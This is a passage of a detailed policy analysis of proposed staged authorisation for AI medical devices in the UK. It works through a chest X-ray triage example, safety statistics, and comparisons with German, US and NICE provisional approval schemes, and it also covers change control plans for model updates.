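The commissioners discussed earlier access in detail on 20 March 2026, when they considered two papers. One proposed accrediting healthcare providers with high levels of AI readiness so that they could offer AI systems to patients sooner. The other proposed a pathway for deploying earlier-stage systems while keeping the confidence of healthcare professionals. According to MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026), a provider is AI-ready if it can show that it has the systems, digital infrastructure, governance, risk frameworks and capabilities to deploy AI safely and effectively.

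The chair stressed that the papers were meant to stimulate discussion and that the proposals were "not under active development". Members disagreed about the proposals' merits and feasibility but agreed on some of the work that would have to come first. "AI readiness" and "novel" AI systems would need definitions, and providers would need incentives to move up through the tiers of the accreditation scheme. Using early-stage systems at scale would also require stronger post-market surveillance.

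Members wanted manufacturers to remain responsible for showing that their systems are safe, perform well and improve patient outcomes. Otherwise, a staged route could shift the cost of testing from companies to hospitals. Members also suggested a fast way to settle disputes, so that long court cases would not interrupt early access. The meeting ended with a warning against delaying everything in search of a single perfect scheme.

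Six months later, the Commission recommended staged authorisation outright. HTN's account of the final report gives accreditation less prominence and describes a product-specific AI readiness toolbox that providers would use to assess themselves. Self-assessment is cheaper and quicker than accreditation, but it protects patients less. A hospital keen to get a new tool early has a reason to judge itself generously, as does a manufacturer that places its own software in Class I. An outside check on readiness would therefore be especially valuable for staged devices.

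### A chest X-ray tool on the staged route

Suppose a company has developed software that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of a radiologist's queue. It has tested the software on archived images from two hospitals but never in live use. The table shows what the press release and HTN's account describe at each step, and what the pathway's designers still have to decide.

| Step | What the Commission proposes | What remains open |
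|---|---|---|
| Entry | New AI models start in suitable settings, such as AI-ready providers | The evidence needed, the meaning of "new", the risk classes covered, who decides |
| Limited use | Close supervision, tight guardrails, extra risk controls | What supervision involves, how many sites and patients, who pays |
| Review | Evidence of safety and performance in real use | The measures and pass marks, any time limit, who judges the evidence |
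| Widening or withdrawal | Fuller authorisation once the evidence supports it | The number of stages, what ends each one, what follows an inconclusive result |

Whether the company can enter the route could depend on how "new" is defined. If the route is only for new kinds of device, the company may not qualify, because hospitals already use other software that prioritises chest X-rays. If it is for any new model, nearly every AI product could apply, and the MHRA and the AI-ready hospitals could soon have more devices than they can supervise. Under the present system, an Approved Body would probably decide whether tests on archived images are enough for entry, but the MHRA would decide under the licensing system that the Health Bill could make possible.

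Limited use might begin at three hospitals. For the first month the software could run without showing staff its results, which they could later compare with the radiologists' reports. After that it could start reordering the queue. A maximum wait would be a sensible safeguard. If a radiologist had to report every image within five days, whatever its rank, the report on a cancer that the software missed would be delayed by a few days at most. The hospitals would also need a way to switch the software off and return to the old queue. All this takes staff time, and a hospital that has to pay for it may prefer to wait until the device has full authorisation.

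A fair review depends on setting the criteria before the stage begins. By the end, the company will have money at stake and the hospitals may have reorganised their work around the software, so both will have reasons to read mixed results favourably. The MHRA could also require a minimum number of cases and set a final deadline. With only a deadline, the stage could end before the hospitals had used the software on enough patients, and with only a minimum, a slow-moving company could keep a provisional device in use for years.

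If the results are good, authorisation could widen in several ways, each needing different evidence. Adding hospitals exposes the software to new scanners and patients. Reducing supervision weakens the protection that may have kept early use safe. Clearing normal X-rays without a radiologist would be a new intended purpose.

Clear evidence of harm would justify withdrawing a device, but inconclusive results are probably harder to handle. The company has a strong reason to finish gathering evidence if permission lapses automatically at the deadline. If permission instead continues until the regulator acts, it can become permanent by default, which is a known risk with provisional approvals of medicines.

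### How it differs from existing arrangements

The UK already has several ways to use a device before full authorisation, or to try one out afterwards. They differ mainly in purpose and in who can allow them.

| Arrangement | Status of the device | Purpose | Who allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged authorisation (proposed) | Limited authorisation | Patient care while gathering evidence | Undecided |
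| Clinical investigation | Usually unauthorised | Research on a set question | The MHRA and a research ethics committee |
| Regulatory sandbox | Authorised or not | Answering a regulatory question | The MHRA |
| Exceptional-use permission | Unauthorised for that use | Meeting an urgent health need | The MHRA |
| Hospital pilot | Already authorised | Deciding whether to adopt it locally | The hospital |

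The closest existing route to staged authorisation is a clinical investigation. For a device without a UKCA or CE mark, the manufacturer must notify the MHRA at least 60 days before starting, and the agency can object. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and participants normally give informed consent. The study follows a protocol and then ends. The chest X-ray company could already take this route to test its software in live use, so staged authorisation has to offer something more. Its likely advantage is that the hospitals could go on using the software in routine care, and other hospitals could join as evidence accumulated.

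Staged authorisation makes the legal position less clear, because a stage designed to gather evidence looks a lot like research. The Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026), which protects the interests of patients in health research, described the boundaries between research, innovation and clinical care as "increasingly blurred" and asked for greater clarity about when AI-related activities count as research. If the evidence-gathering in a stage counts as research, hospitals may also need research approvals, which could remove much of the gain in speed. Otherwise, patients could lose protections they would have had in a study of the same device.

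Staged authorisation differs from exceptional-use permission and from local pilots. Exceptional-use permission requires an urgent need and the lack of a suitable authorised alternative. The MHRA used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let NHS Test and Trace supply home testing kits. A promising X-ray tool would rarely qualify, since radiologists can read the images without it. In a local pilot, a hospital tests whether an authorised device saves it time or money, and it can stop without affecting the device's authorisation elsewhere.

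The Commission recommended wider use of sandboxes separately from staged authorisation. According to HTN, they would be used partly to develop and test safe deployment pathways. The MHRA could therefore use a sandbox to work out how a staged route should operate before offering it to manufacturers generally.

### What a period of limited use can show

Suppose the three hospitals use the software on 3,000 X-rays and find no serious harm. The true rate of harm need not be zero, because a rare event can easily fail to occur in 3,000 cases. If each case carries a probability of harm *p*, the probability of seeing no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

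Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 3,000 cases the bound is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 cases would be less than 5%. A single case of serious harm would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

The bound is much weaker for smaller groups. Suppose 150 of the X-rays come from patients in one ethnic group, and 2% of all the patients X-rayed have lung cancer. The hospitals can then ask how often the software misses a cancer, as well as how often patients are seriously harmed.

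| Group | Patients | Event that did not occur | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,000 | Serious harm | 0.1% |
| One ethnic group | 150 | Serious harm | 2% |
| Everyone with lung cancer | 60 | A missed cancer | 5% |
| Patients in that ethnic group with lung cancer | 3 | A missed cancer | 63% |

The software found all three cancers in the last row's group, but three cases are too few to rule out that it would miss more than half of such cancers in the long run. To bring the bound on serious harm for this group down to 1 in 1,000, the hospitals would need 3,000 such patients, which means about 60,000 X-rays in total. If each hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a month, that would take 20 months instead of one. Recruiting more hospitals that serve this group would be quicker.

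These figures also assume that the hospitals notice every case of harm. If they notice only half, the upper bound doubles to 1 in 500. Undercounting is a realistic worry for lung cancer, because three busy hospitals could collect 3,000 X-rays in a month, but a missed cancer may not come to light for a year or more. The review would have to wait that long or use a second reading of the images to find missed cancers sooner.

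The reviewers would also need a comparison with care that does not use the software. If late reports already caused serious harm to 1 patient in 2,000, an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 could not rule out that the software had nearly doubled the rate. The hospitals should also measure whether patients with cancer get their reports sooner, because software that left the queue unchanged would cause no harm but bring no benefit.

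Supervision makes the results harder to interpret. If a device made a dangerous error in 1 of every 300 cases and the clinicians checking it caught 90% of these errors, it would make about ten such errors over 3,000 cases, and on average one would reach a patient. There is a 37% chance that none would. The stage could easily finish without harm, although the device would be expected to harm about ten patients in the same number of cases if nobody checked it.

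For this reason, the hospitals should record the errors that clinicians correct. HTN reports that one public body similarly asked the Commission for post-market surveillance to cover false negatives and near misses. Without a record of corrected errors, a stage without harm can support wider use under the same supervision, but it cannot justify reducing that supervision.

### How far the learner-driver comparison works

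For the X-ray tool, the radiologist is the nearest equivalent to a driving instructor but is in a weaker position. An instructor sits beside one learner, sees the same road and may have a second brake pedal. If the software wrongly puts an X-ray showing cancer at the back of the queue, the radiologist may not see it for days. Human checking can also become less thorough as staff come to trust a device. In practice, several parties would share the instructor's job. Radiologists would correct individual errors, the hospital would watch for patterns, and the manufacturer would have to fix faults.

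Unless the conditions of the authorisation assign these duties, clinicians could be blamed for problems they cannot control. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors in legal disputes, welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink". She was disappointed, however, that the report made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. The comparison with a learner does not help here, because software, unlike a learner driver, cannot be sued. AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, as the law firm Browne Jacobson notes in *AI in healthcare*, so a person or organisation must always answer for its mistakes.

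In a driving test, an examiner who did not teach the learner applies the same published standard to everyone. Staged authorisation has no agreed equivalent yet. If the manufacturer and its partner hospitals chose the measures, collected the data and judged the results, they would be assessing their own work. Someone independent should decide whether to grant full approval, using criteria published in advance.

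A driving test also makes learners show particular skills, whereas a safety record depends on which situations happened to arise. The MHRA could combine the two approaches by keeping a set of archived X-rays that manufacturers never see and testing the software on it. The set could include many patients with rare conditions or from small groups, which would partly solve the problem of the three cancers. Hospitals would still have to find out in live use how radiologists respond to the software and whether the reordered queue helps patients, because archived X-rays cannot test either.

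The comparison with a learner driver is weakest when the model is updated, because a new version is in some ways a different driver using the same licence. Suppose the company replaces its model after 2,000 of the 3,000 X-rays. If the earlier results do not carry over, the new version has a record of only 1,000 cases, and the upper bound on the rate of serious harm rises to about 1 in 330. How much of the earlier evidence still counts depends on what changed, so the conditions of a stage would need to specify which updates restart it. Banning all updates would ensure that all the evidence came from the same version, but could leave patients exposed to a fault that the company already knew how to fix.

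### What patients would know and agree to

According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, the Commission's proposals would give patients a "new expectation to be informed" about AI in their care. A patient whose X-ray is read with the help of a device under staged authorisation may also want to know that the device is not yet fully authorised and that the hospital is still gathering evidence about its safety. A notice saying only "we use AI to help read X-rays" would leave out the information most relevant to the patient's decision.

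Telling patients about a device is also different from asking for their consent. Hospitals do not normally seek separate consent for each authorised piece of software, while participants in a clinical investigation usually have to agree beforehand. A staged device falls between these cases. For the X-ray tool, a clear notice and a right to opt out might be enough, because a radiologist still reads every image and the X-ray of a patient who opts out can keep its ordinary place in the queue. The case for asking each patient first would be stronger for a device that recommended drug doses, because it could affect treatment much more directly. Either way, emergency patients who cannot answer would need a separate rule.

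Letting people opt out could bias the evidence, because those who opt out may differ from those who stay. In a survey described in Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI*, 49% of the public said they would use a proposed AI feature offering advice on non-urgent care, and 32% said they would not. Far fewer people might object to software that only reorders X-rays. But a March 2026 survey of 2,093 UK adults, reported in King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare*, found a consistent divide between men and women on almost every measure. If opt-outs followed a similar pattern, one sex would be under-represented in the evidence. The hospitals should therefore count opt-outs by age, sex and ethnic group, which would show any imbalance without pressuring anyone to take part.

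The available research on public opinion does not show a mandate for earlier access. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) draws on polling and on the public workshops that informed the Commission. The workshops' main result, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, was that participants saw significant potential in AI but put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption. Staged authorisation would satisfy the wish for oversight if the supervision were real. It fits less well with the priority on accuracy, because a device would reach patients before anyone knew how accurate it was in ordinary care. Patients might accept that more readily for a device that meets a serious need than for one that saves a hospital some time.

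### Whether AI-ready hospitals can represent the rest

Results from the hospitals best able to supervise a new device may be a poor guide to how it will perform elsewhere. A large teaching hospital is likely to have newer scanners, more specialist radiologists and staff who can analyse the results. A small hospital might have an older scanner and no radiologist on site at night. If all 3,000 X-rays came from teaching hospitals, the upper bound of 1 in 1,000 would apply only to similar hospitals, and adding more X-rays from teaching hospitals would not extend it to the small one.

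Staged authorisation also raises a question of fairness. According to the foreword to the Commission's report, readers should judge every recommendation by its effect on everyone, not only on the majority. If the staged route were confined to well-equipped hospitals, their patients would be the first to experience a device's benefits or harms. Patients elsewhere would wait longer, and might then receive a device that nobody had tested in settings like theirs.

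There is still a good argument for starting in well-equipped hospitals. When little is known about a device, it is safer to use it where staff are most likely to notice its errors and can switch it off. But it is a problem if evidence is gathered only there. A later stage could require a mix of hospitals, including some with older equipment, before the device received full authorisation. The MHRA could also limit authorisation to the kinds of hospital where the device had done well, and widen it as others produced results.

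The Commission's toolbox would be specific to each product, which might help more hospitals take part. A small hospital could show that it was ready for one X-ray tool without being ready for every kind of AI. The tiers that commissioners discussed in March could also help if the incentives included money and staff. A larger hospital might also check results for its smaller neighbours, although it could not see everything that happened on their wards.

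These measures would make a staged route slower and more expensive, and manufacturers with a CE mark would not need to use it. The MHRA will therefore have to decide how much variety among hospitals to require before full authorisation. Results from too narrow a range of hospitals may not hold for the patients who receive the device later, but requiring too much variety may deter the manufacturers whose devices most need supervised testing.

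## What earlier provisional approval schemes show

Some existing schemes let patients use products before the evidence is complete, provided the manufacturer supplies the rest later. Germany pays for health apps during a trial period, and the United States approves some cancer drugs on preliminary evidence. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use and pay for, recommends some devices while their makers are still gathering data.

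| | German health apps | US cancer drugs | NICE early-use guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the product gains | Payment by health insurers | Permission to sell | A recommendation for NHS use |
| Needed at entry | Low risk class, technical and privacy checks, a study plan | An effect on an early measure, such as tumour size | A plausible benefit and manageable risks |
| Still owed | Proof of better health or better care | A trial confirming benefit to patients | Answers to uncertainties that NICE lists |
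| Deadline | 12 months, or 24 at most | Set for each drug | Normally 3 years |
| If the evidence fails or never comes | Removal from the list | The regulator can withdraw approval | NICE may withdraw the recommendation |

Of the three schemes, only the American one determines whether a company may sell its product. The German apps and the devices NICE assesses need a CE or UKCA mark regardless, so a product that fails either scheme's assessment loses its funding or its recommendation but can stay on the market.

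### German health apps

Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe apps for conditions such as depression, tinnitus and back pain. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides within three months whether to list an app, and statutory health insurers must pay for any app on the list. If the manufacturer has not yet proved a benefit, BfArM can list the app provisionally. The manufacturer must submit a study plan from an independent institution and then has 12 months, or at most 24, to prove the benefit. For apps in Class IIb, the riskiest class on the list, the manufacturer must prove the benefit before the app is listed.

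The national association of these insurers, the GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), counted 74 listed apps by the end of 2025, of which 60 had entered provisionally. BfArM had made 34 of the 60 permanent and removed 16, while ten were still in their trial period. About a third of the 50 completed trials ended in removal. One in five of the apps made permanent stayed listed only for a narrower range of uses than it had started with.

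Decisions usually came late. The average trial lasted 20 months. According to the association's list, only four of the 34 confirmed apps finished within 12 months, and half took 24 months or longer.

The evidence that manufacturers eventually submitted was fairly strong. The *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), published by the app makers' own association, Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, states that the manufacturers of all the permanently listed apps had submitted randomised controlled trials. Entry checks also kept many products out. More than 200 manufacturers had applied by December 2024, according to the health ministry, the Bundesgesundheitsministerium, but only 56 apps were on the list. Removal does not always mean that a trial failed. McKinsey's *E-Health Monitor 2025* (2025) found that four of the first ten removals were at the manufacturer's request, which could reflect poor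 results, low sales or a lack of money to finish the study.

The trial periods were expensive because of how Germany sets prices. Manufacturers choose their own prices for the first year, and these averaged €544, typically for 90 days of use. The prices insurers later negotiated averaged €227. A negotiated price applies from the 13th month, but negotiations cannot start until the trial ends, so insurers keep paying the higher price and reclaim the difference afterwards. They cannot reclaim anything from the first year, even if the manufacturer never proves a benefit.

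For example, an app might cost €550 and have 5,000 users in its second year. If BfArM confirms it and the negotiated price is €230, the company owes the insurers €1.6 million. If BfArM removes it, the price for that year normally drops to zero and the company owes €2.75 million, just as its income from insurers stops. Nine manufacturers had filed for insolvency by the end of 2025, and the GKV-Spitzenverband fears that more than €25 million in claims over removed apps may go unpaid.

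The association estimates that insurers have paid €119 million above negotiated prices since 2020, out of total spending of about €400 million. First-year payments for all 16 removed apps came to about €7.5 million, so failed apps account for only part of the excess. The association represents the insurers who pay these bills, and it wants Germany to abolish provisional listing. BVMed, the German medical technology association, called the insurer association's conclusions one-sided and asked for a discussion of whether opaque or very high requirements were part of the problem.

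Removal can be delayed even when the deadline is firm. BfArM provisionally listed sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine, in October 2022, and removed it 24 months later because it saw no proof of benefit. During the manufacturer's legal challenge, a court ordered BfArM to put the app back on the list, so insurers had to resume paying €690 for it until a higher court's decision led to its final removal on 22 January 2026. (The figures above include it among the ten apps still in their trial period.) The company became insolvent in the meantime, so insurers may lose more than €10 million. Ending the app's right to payment took about 15 months, although the manufacturer could have switched it off within hours.

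The German results are encouraging about deadlines but provide little evidence about harm. The apps are low-risk, and BfArM's removals were for lack of proven benefit, which is a much less serious failure than missing a cancer. Germany also made provisional apps available to any insured patient with the right diagnosis, whereas the Commission proposes confining staged devices to selected clinics.

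### US cancer drugs

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that does not itself benefit the patient but is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The manufacturer must still complete a confirmatory trial (American Association for Cancer Research, *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, 2024). If that trial shows a clinical benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one.

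*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, identified 129 accelerated approvals for cancer between 2013 and 2023, of which 46 had more than five years of follow-up. According to AACR, the FDA had converted 63% of these to regular approval, and 22% had been withdrawn. The remaining 15%, or seven approvals, were still provisional after a median of 6.3 years.

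Only 20 of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, which the researchers defined as longer survival or better quality of life. The FDA converted 29 to regular approval, so at least nine gained it without evidence of either benefit. These drugs may still help patients, because the FDA can accept other results, such as a longer time before the cancer grows, and a trial may end too early to detect a difference in survival. But a patient could easily assume that regular approval means a drug has been shown to extend life. The number with a benefit may be even lower than 20. OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* reports that where trials were still running, the researchers used whatever survival and quality-of-life data were available, which could have overestimated the benefit.

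The typical time to conversion also rose over the study period, from 1.6 to 3.6 years. Trials are probably slow partly because patients have little incentive to join a study in which they might not receive a drug they could get from their own doctor. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. All 46 approvals came before that change, so they provide no evidence of whether it has helped.

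The scheme did give people with few other options access to drugs. Ian Liu, the study's lead author, told RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, that this access was a good thing.

A drug does not change after approval, so the results of a six-year confirmatory trial still apply to the drug on sale. A trial that long would be much less useful for an AI device, because the manufacturer could have replaced the model several times before the trial ended. But results from a busy diagnostic tool accumulate quickly, so some questions about its accuracy should take much less time to answer.

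The problem of surrogate endpoints carries over more directly. For the chest X-ray tool described earlier, the obvious early measure is how quickly patients with cancer get their reports. Faster reports help only if treatment also starts sooner, which depends on whether the hospital has free scanners, clinics and surgeons. A reviewer who granted full approval on reporting times alone would repeat the American pattern. Recruitment could also be a problem, because once most hospitals have the software, it is hard to find comparison hospitals without it.

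### NICE's early recommendations

NICE launched its early value assessments in 2022 and now calls them early-use guidance. A committee considers whether a product could plausibly meet an unmet need and offer value for money, and whether the NHS can manage the risks of using it early. It can then recommend use while evidence is gathered, use only in research, or no use. Under NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, hospitals may pay for products recommended for use while evidence is gathered from core NHS funds, but should use them only during the planned evidence collection.

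Harmala, Unwin and colleagues, in *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, counted 33 evaluations of digital products since 2010, 28 of them by the early-use route. NICE had published 27 and recommended at least one product for conditional or routine use in 23 of them. But a single assessment often covers many competing products, and the share of products recommended is lower. Wong and McArthur, in *Learning While Using*, looked at the 12 early assessments that NICE published or updated between June 2025 and June 2026. NICE allowed early use of 41 of the 89 products. It recommended none of the AI tools for reading heart ultrasound scans in suspected heart failure.

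Far less is known about what happened afterwards. In *NICE's early value assessment*, Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025) found that NICE had published 21 assessments by May 2025 and recommended evidence generation in 19. None of the 19 had completed it, but this was not yet a failure because most companies had three years and the first reassessments were due in 2026. The researchers work for a group that writes assessments for NICE, so they know the process well but also have a stake in it.

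In February 2023 NICE published its first early value assessment, which recommended four online therapy programmes for children with anxiety or low mood. The deadline has passed, but in March 2026 the recommendations were unchanged and NICE gave no date for a review. It said it would review the guidance "if there is new evidence that is likely to change the recommendations". Under that rule, a provisional recommendation can continue indefinitely if no new evidence arrives.

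In a second case, in September 2023, NICE allowed the NHS to use nine AI tools that outline tumours and healthy organs on scans before radiotherapy. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning*, NICE told the companies to report every year and to submit their evidence within three years. Those three years ended in September 2026, and NICE does not appear to have published a decision on routine use. The topic was on NICE's *Awaiting development* list in March 2026, which may mean that NICE plans to re-evaluate the tools.

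NICE can act sooner. Its *Processes for developing guidance in the HealthTech programme* provides for checks after six months, 12 months and then every year. NICE can withdraw a recommendation if a company stops taking part or if its data will not answer the essential questions. But it does not have to, and a company that is running late can ask for an extension. Lovell and colleagues add that the agreements set no quality standards for the data and no clear penalty for poor data, apart from a greater risk of a negative decision at the end. They fear that companies will fail to collect the data they agreed to, as many have with medicines that the NHS funds provisionally.

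Money is another obstacle. Companies must pay for the evidence themselves, and the only round of public funding so far has supported seven projects. Hospitals pay to train staff and connect a product to their computer systems, and they cannot recover that money if NICE later decides against the product. Removing it may cost still more, so a hospital may find it hard to give up a tool even if a technician could disable it in minutes.

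NICE's scheme is the most useful of these for understanding how staged authorisation might work in practice, because the same hospitals would be collecting the data, often on the same kinds of product. A company on the staged route might have to satisfy the MHRA about safety and NICE about value at the same time. Using a single study for both would save hospitals a good deal of work. In its plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, NICE commits to coordinating with the MHRA on evidence needs and to working out how to evaluate AI products that change.

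### Two American pilots for software

The FDA has twice tried to design an earlier route to market specifically for software. In its precertification pilot, which began in 2017 with nine companies including Apple and Samsung, it assessed the developer before the product. A company that could show it built and monitored software well would face a lighter review of each new device, or none for some low-risk devices. It would then track how its devices performed in use.

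The pilot never became a permanent scheme. In its closing report of September 2022, the FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing legal powers and that a new system of this kind would need legislation. The pilot therefore provides no record of devices that succeeded or failed after lighter review. The MHRA, which is exploring staged authorisation before Parliament has passed the Health Bill, could likewise test a good deal under existing law and then find that it has no power to adopt what it has tested.

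The newer pilot avoids this problem by leaving the law as it is and not enforcing part of it. The FDA announced TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) in December 2025 for devices that help people manage chronic conditions, including diabetes, high blood pressure, long-term pain and depression. A manufacturer can ask the FDA not to enforce certain rules, including the requirement for authorisation before sale, according to Mondaq's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices*. In return, the manufacturer must collect data from real use and share them with the agency. McDermott's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot* explains that these data are meant to support a later marketing application.

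TEMPO is the closest of these schemes to staged authorisation, because it allows supervised use of a device that has not yet been authorised. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* reports that the FDA plans to take ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas and will choose only devices that pose no serious risk. AI tools are eligible. A clinician must supervise the patient's treatment, and patients must give an enhanced form of consent, which includes being told about the pilot. The design includes access to payment through ACCESS, a Medicare programme that began in July 2026 and in which the devices are to be used.

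TEMPO has moved slowly so far. The FDA named its first participant on 22 July 2026, more than seven months after the launch. It chose Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors (Med-Tech World, *FDA selects Dexcom as first participant in TEMPO pilot*). Dexcom's device is intended to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA selects 1st digital health device pilot participant*). The FDA was still accepting expressions of interest then and had set no closing date. At the launch, the law firm Morgan Lewis had argued in *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) that the agency gave manufacturers little concrete detail about what they would gain. There are no results yet on how the devices perform, or on what happens to a manufacturer with disappointing data.

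### When provisional permission ended in a decision

The schemes differ most clearly in what happens if nobody acts. German listings are meant to lapse at the deadline, whereas NICE recommendations and accelerated approvals continue until someone withdraws them. Germany had settled 50 of its 60 provisional listings within about five years. Factors other than the deadline may have contributed, including studies that were cheaper and treatments that were shorter than in cancer care.

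An expiry date is effective only if it can still be enforced after an appeal. Given the sinCephalea case, a British scheme would benefit from specifying in law whether a device stays in use while an appeal is heard. Continued use at a reduced price might be acceptable if the main problem is that the device has not proved useful, but use should stop until the appeal is over if the dispute is about safety.

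Companies also need money to pay for the study. Germany gave them generous prices and then asked for much of the money back, which left the companies that had failed with the largest debts. NICE offers most companies no money for research. A lower fixed price during the provisional period, with a higher one after confirmation, would avoid large repayments and still reward a company for finishing. The staged route would need some such arrangement, because hospitals don't have to buy a device just because a company is allowed to sell it.

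A provisional approval scheme needs a demanding test as well as a final decision. The FDA reached final decisions on 39 of the 46 older cancer approvals, a higher share than Germany managed with its apps, but some of the drugs it confirmed had not been shown to help patients live longer or better. The criteria set in advance for a staged device would therefore need to measure benefit to patients. Some hospitals without the device should also already be providing comparison data when the stage begins.

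A very short deadline would also have drawbacks. If BfArM had enforced its normal 12-month limit without exception, 30 of the 34 apps it eventually confirmed would have left the list before their evidence was ready. Some makers would no doubt have worked faster, but others would have run smaller, weaker trials or not applied at all. An extension is easier to defend when a company has already recruited most of its patients than when it has yet to start, and a regulator can check this in the study's records.

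## Approving changes to a model in advance

Under the current rules in Great Britain, a manufacturer that improves a certified AI device cannot always release the new version straight away, because an Approved Body may have to reassess the device after a "significant" change. Suppose the hospitals using the chest X-ray tool buy new scanners, and the share of cancers it flags falls from 92% to 85%. The company retrains the model on images from the new scanners and brings the share back to 92%. If the hospitals see 60 patients with lung cancer a month and reassessment takes six months, the old version will leave about 25 more cancers at the back of the queue than the new one would have.

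Reassessment also protects patients, because an update meant to help can do harm. Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) pointed out that when a model retrains, small changes in the data or the model can have dramatic effects. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is intended to keep the safety check while avoiding the delay. The manufacturer agrees in advance with the regulator or assessor which changes it may make and how it must test each one. If an update passes those tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new assessment.

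According to HTN, the Commission wants the MHRA to provide clear ways of managing and authorising changes before they happen. But the Commission also expects that, as devices become more adaptive, identifying changes before sale will become "more difficult and impractical" under the current framework. A PCCP can cover only changes that someone foresaw, so companies will still have to work out whether any other change is significant.

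### Which changes are significant

The MHRA's report on the second phase of the AI Airlock found that companies struggle to apply the existing test. The guidance for British law is old, so many manufacturers use newer EU guidance written for different regulations. Approved Bodies are still working out how to treat AI and often decide case by case.

Version 1.1 of PANProfiler Colorectal, the bowel cancer software described earlier, performed better than version 1.0 and kept the same clinical claim, decision logic and risk class. Current guidance does not make clear whether this update was significant. Faced with that uncertainty, a company might delay an improvement by submitting everything again, or release an update that needed more scrutiny.

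The MHRA has drafted a flowchart for assessing changes. It starts with whether a change alters the intended purpose, then covers what has changed in the product or model, and ends with the effect on risk and the regulatory response. Experts from industry, the NHS, regulators and universities tried it in February 2026. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records their views, which are not the agency's policy.

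| Change | What participants thought |
|---|---|
| Extending use from adults to children | Likely to be significant |
| Giving a tool for professionals to the public | Significant, in most participants' view |
| Raising the device's risk class | Needs formal reassessment |
| Reducing human checks | More likely to be significant, but hard to classify |
| Adding training data from patients the device already covers | May not be significant, depending on the testing |
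| Refining the instructions given to a language model | Lower risk, and may fit within a PCCP |

These answers depend on how a change affects patients and users, and hardly at all on how much of the software it alters. One example from participants was a shifted decimal point, which takes a programmer seconds to make but could lead a clinician to misread a result by a factor of ten.

Participants disagreed about how closely regulators should be involved. Some thought most changes needed oversight, while others would have allowed a lighter review even for significant ones. If every significant change requires a full reassessment, a company has a strong incentive to argue that its change is minor. Lighter review would reduce that incentive, because the company could usually expect only a short review of the part that changed.

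### What a plan contains

A plan for the chest X-ray tool might look like this:

| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining on images from new scanners, with no new purpose, users or patient groups |
| Method | Where the images come from, who labels them, and how the company keeps test images out of training |
| Acceptance thresholds | Minimum sensitivity and specificity, overall and for each main patient group |
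| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others |
| Notice and rollback | What the company tells hospitals, and what makes it restore the previous version |

The thresholds need the most care, because an update can improve one measure at the expense of another. Suppose a new version raises sensitivity from 92% to 94% but lowers specificity from 95% to 90%. Among 1,000 people of whom 2% have cancer, it would on average find 0.4 more cancers and raise 49 more false alarms, or more than 120 for each extra cancer found. This version would meet the requirements of a plan that set a minimum only for sensitivity. A large sample can also make a trivial difference statistically significant, so the MHRA advises manufacturers to justify their thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds.

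The most detailed plan from the Airlock was for Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that uses a large language model to summarise patients' notes. According to the NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, the aim was to explore how regulation could allow faster, more frequent updates. The plan covered changes to the tool's instructions, its reference data, its underlying model and the settings of its monitoring system. For each type of change, it specified a trigger, the evidence required, a red, amber or green status and a human sign-off.

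NHS England used the same measures to monitor Safe Summarisation in use and to decide whether to allow a change. They included how often the tool invented content, how well the notes supported its summaries and how complete the summaries were. The system blocked any new version that missed a threshold. Using the same measures for both is sensible, because a company that tested updates on one set and monitored the device on another might not notice that an approved update had made things worse. But the measures were largely automatic, and the Airlock found that a second language model cannot be the only check on the first one's output, so clinicians would still have to review a sample.

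Workshop participants thought a plan should also define when a company must restore an earlier version of the model, and that any rollback for safety reasons should feed into post-market surveillance. Some faults might require a hospital to return to working without AI, which could be hard if it has since cut the staff or dropped the procedures it used before.

Participants also wanted clearer rules on telling users about changes. A change to a device's output, thresholds or interpretation might require an automatic notice, while a release note might be enough for a minor fix. For example, radiologists who know that a tool missed small tumours may have learned to look harder for them. After an update, they need to know whether it has fixed that weakness and whether it has introduced another.

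It is unsettled whether poor results in use can trigger a planned update. The X-ray company might want to retrain automatically whenever sensitivity falls below 90%. Participants saw value in such triggers but noted that PCCPs are not generally meant to address device failures. This limit makes sense if the cause of the fall is unknown, because retraining could hide a fault the company ought to investigate.

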